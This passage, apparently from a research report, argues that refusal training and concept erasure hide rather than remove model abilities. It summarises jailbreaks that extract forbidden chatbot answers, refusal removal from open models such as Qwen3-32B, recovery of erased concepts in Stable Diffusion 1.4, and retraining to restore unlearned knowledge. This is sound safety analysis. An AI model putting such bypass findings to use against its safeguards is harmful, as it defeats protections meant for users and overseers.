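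Strong evidence indicates that refusals leave a model's abilities intact. Wei and colleagues got forbidden answers from chatbots without changing their weights, and a correct answer that wasn't in the prompt must have come from the model. People can remove refusals from open models altogether, and the Qwen3-32B version used in White Circle's attack was still capable without them.

The evidence for image generators is about as strong for the 2023 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Several teams recovered erased concepts in different ways without changing the weights, and a control by Pham and colleagues makes it unlikely that the model was relearning them. The results for objects are more reliable than those for nudity, because most nudity results depend on NudeNet, a detector that missed many explicit images in White Circle's check. The evidence is weaker for the newest methods and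 generators, and some of the attacks supply part of the image themselves.

Erasure is more like unlearning, in which developers train a language model to lose particular knowledge, than like refusal training. Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned knowledge, in some cases with a little further training. Results that involve further training are harder to interpret, since the model may relearn a fact instead of recovering it. Pham and colleagues excluded further training from their tests because it is a trivial way to restore an erased concept, but people who download a generator can still train it on pictures of that concept.
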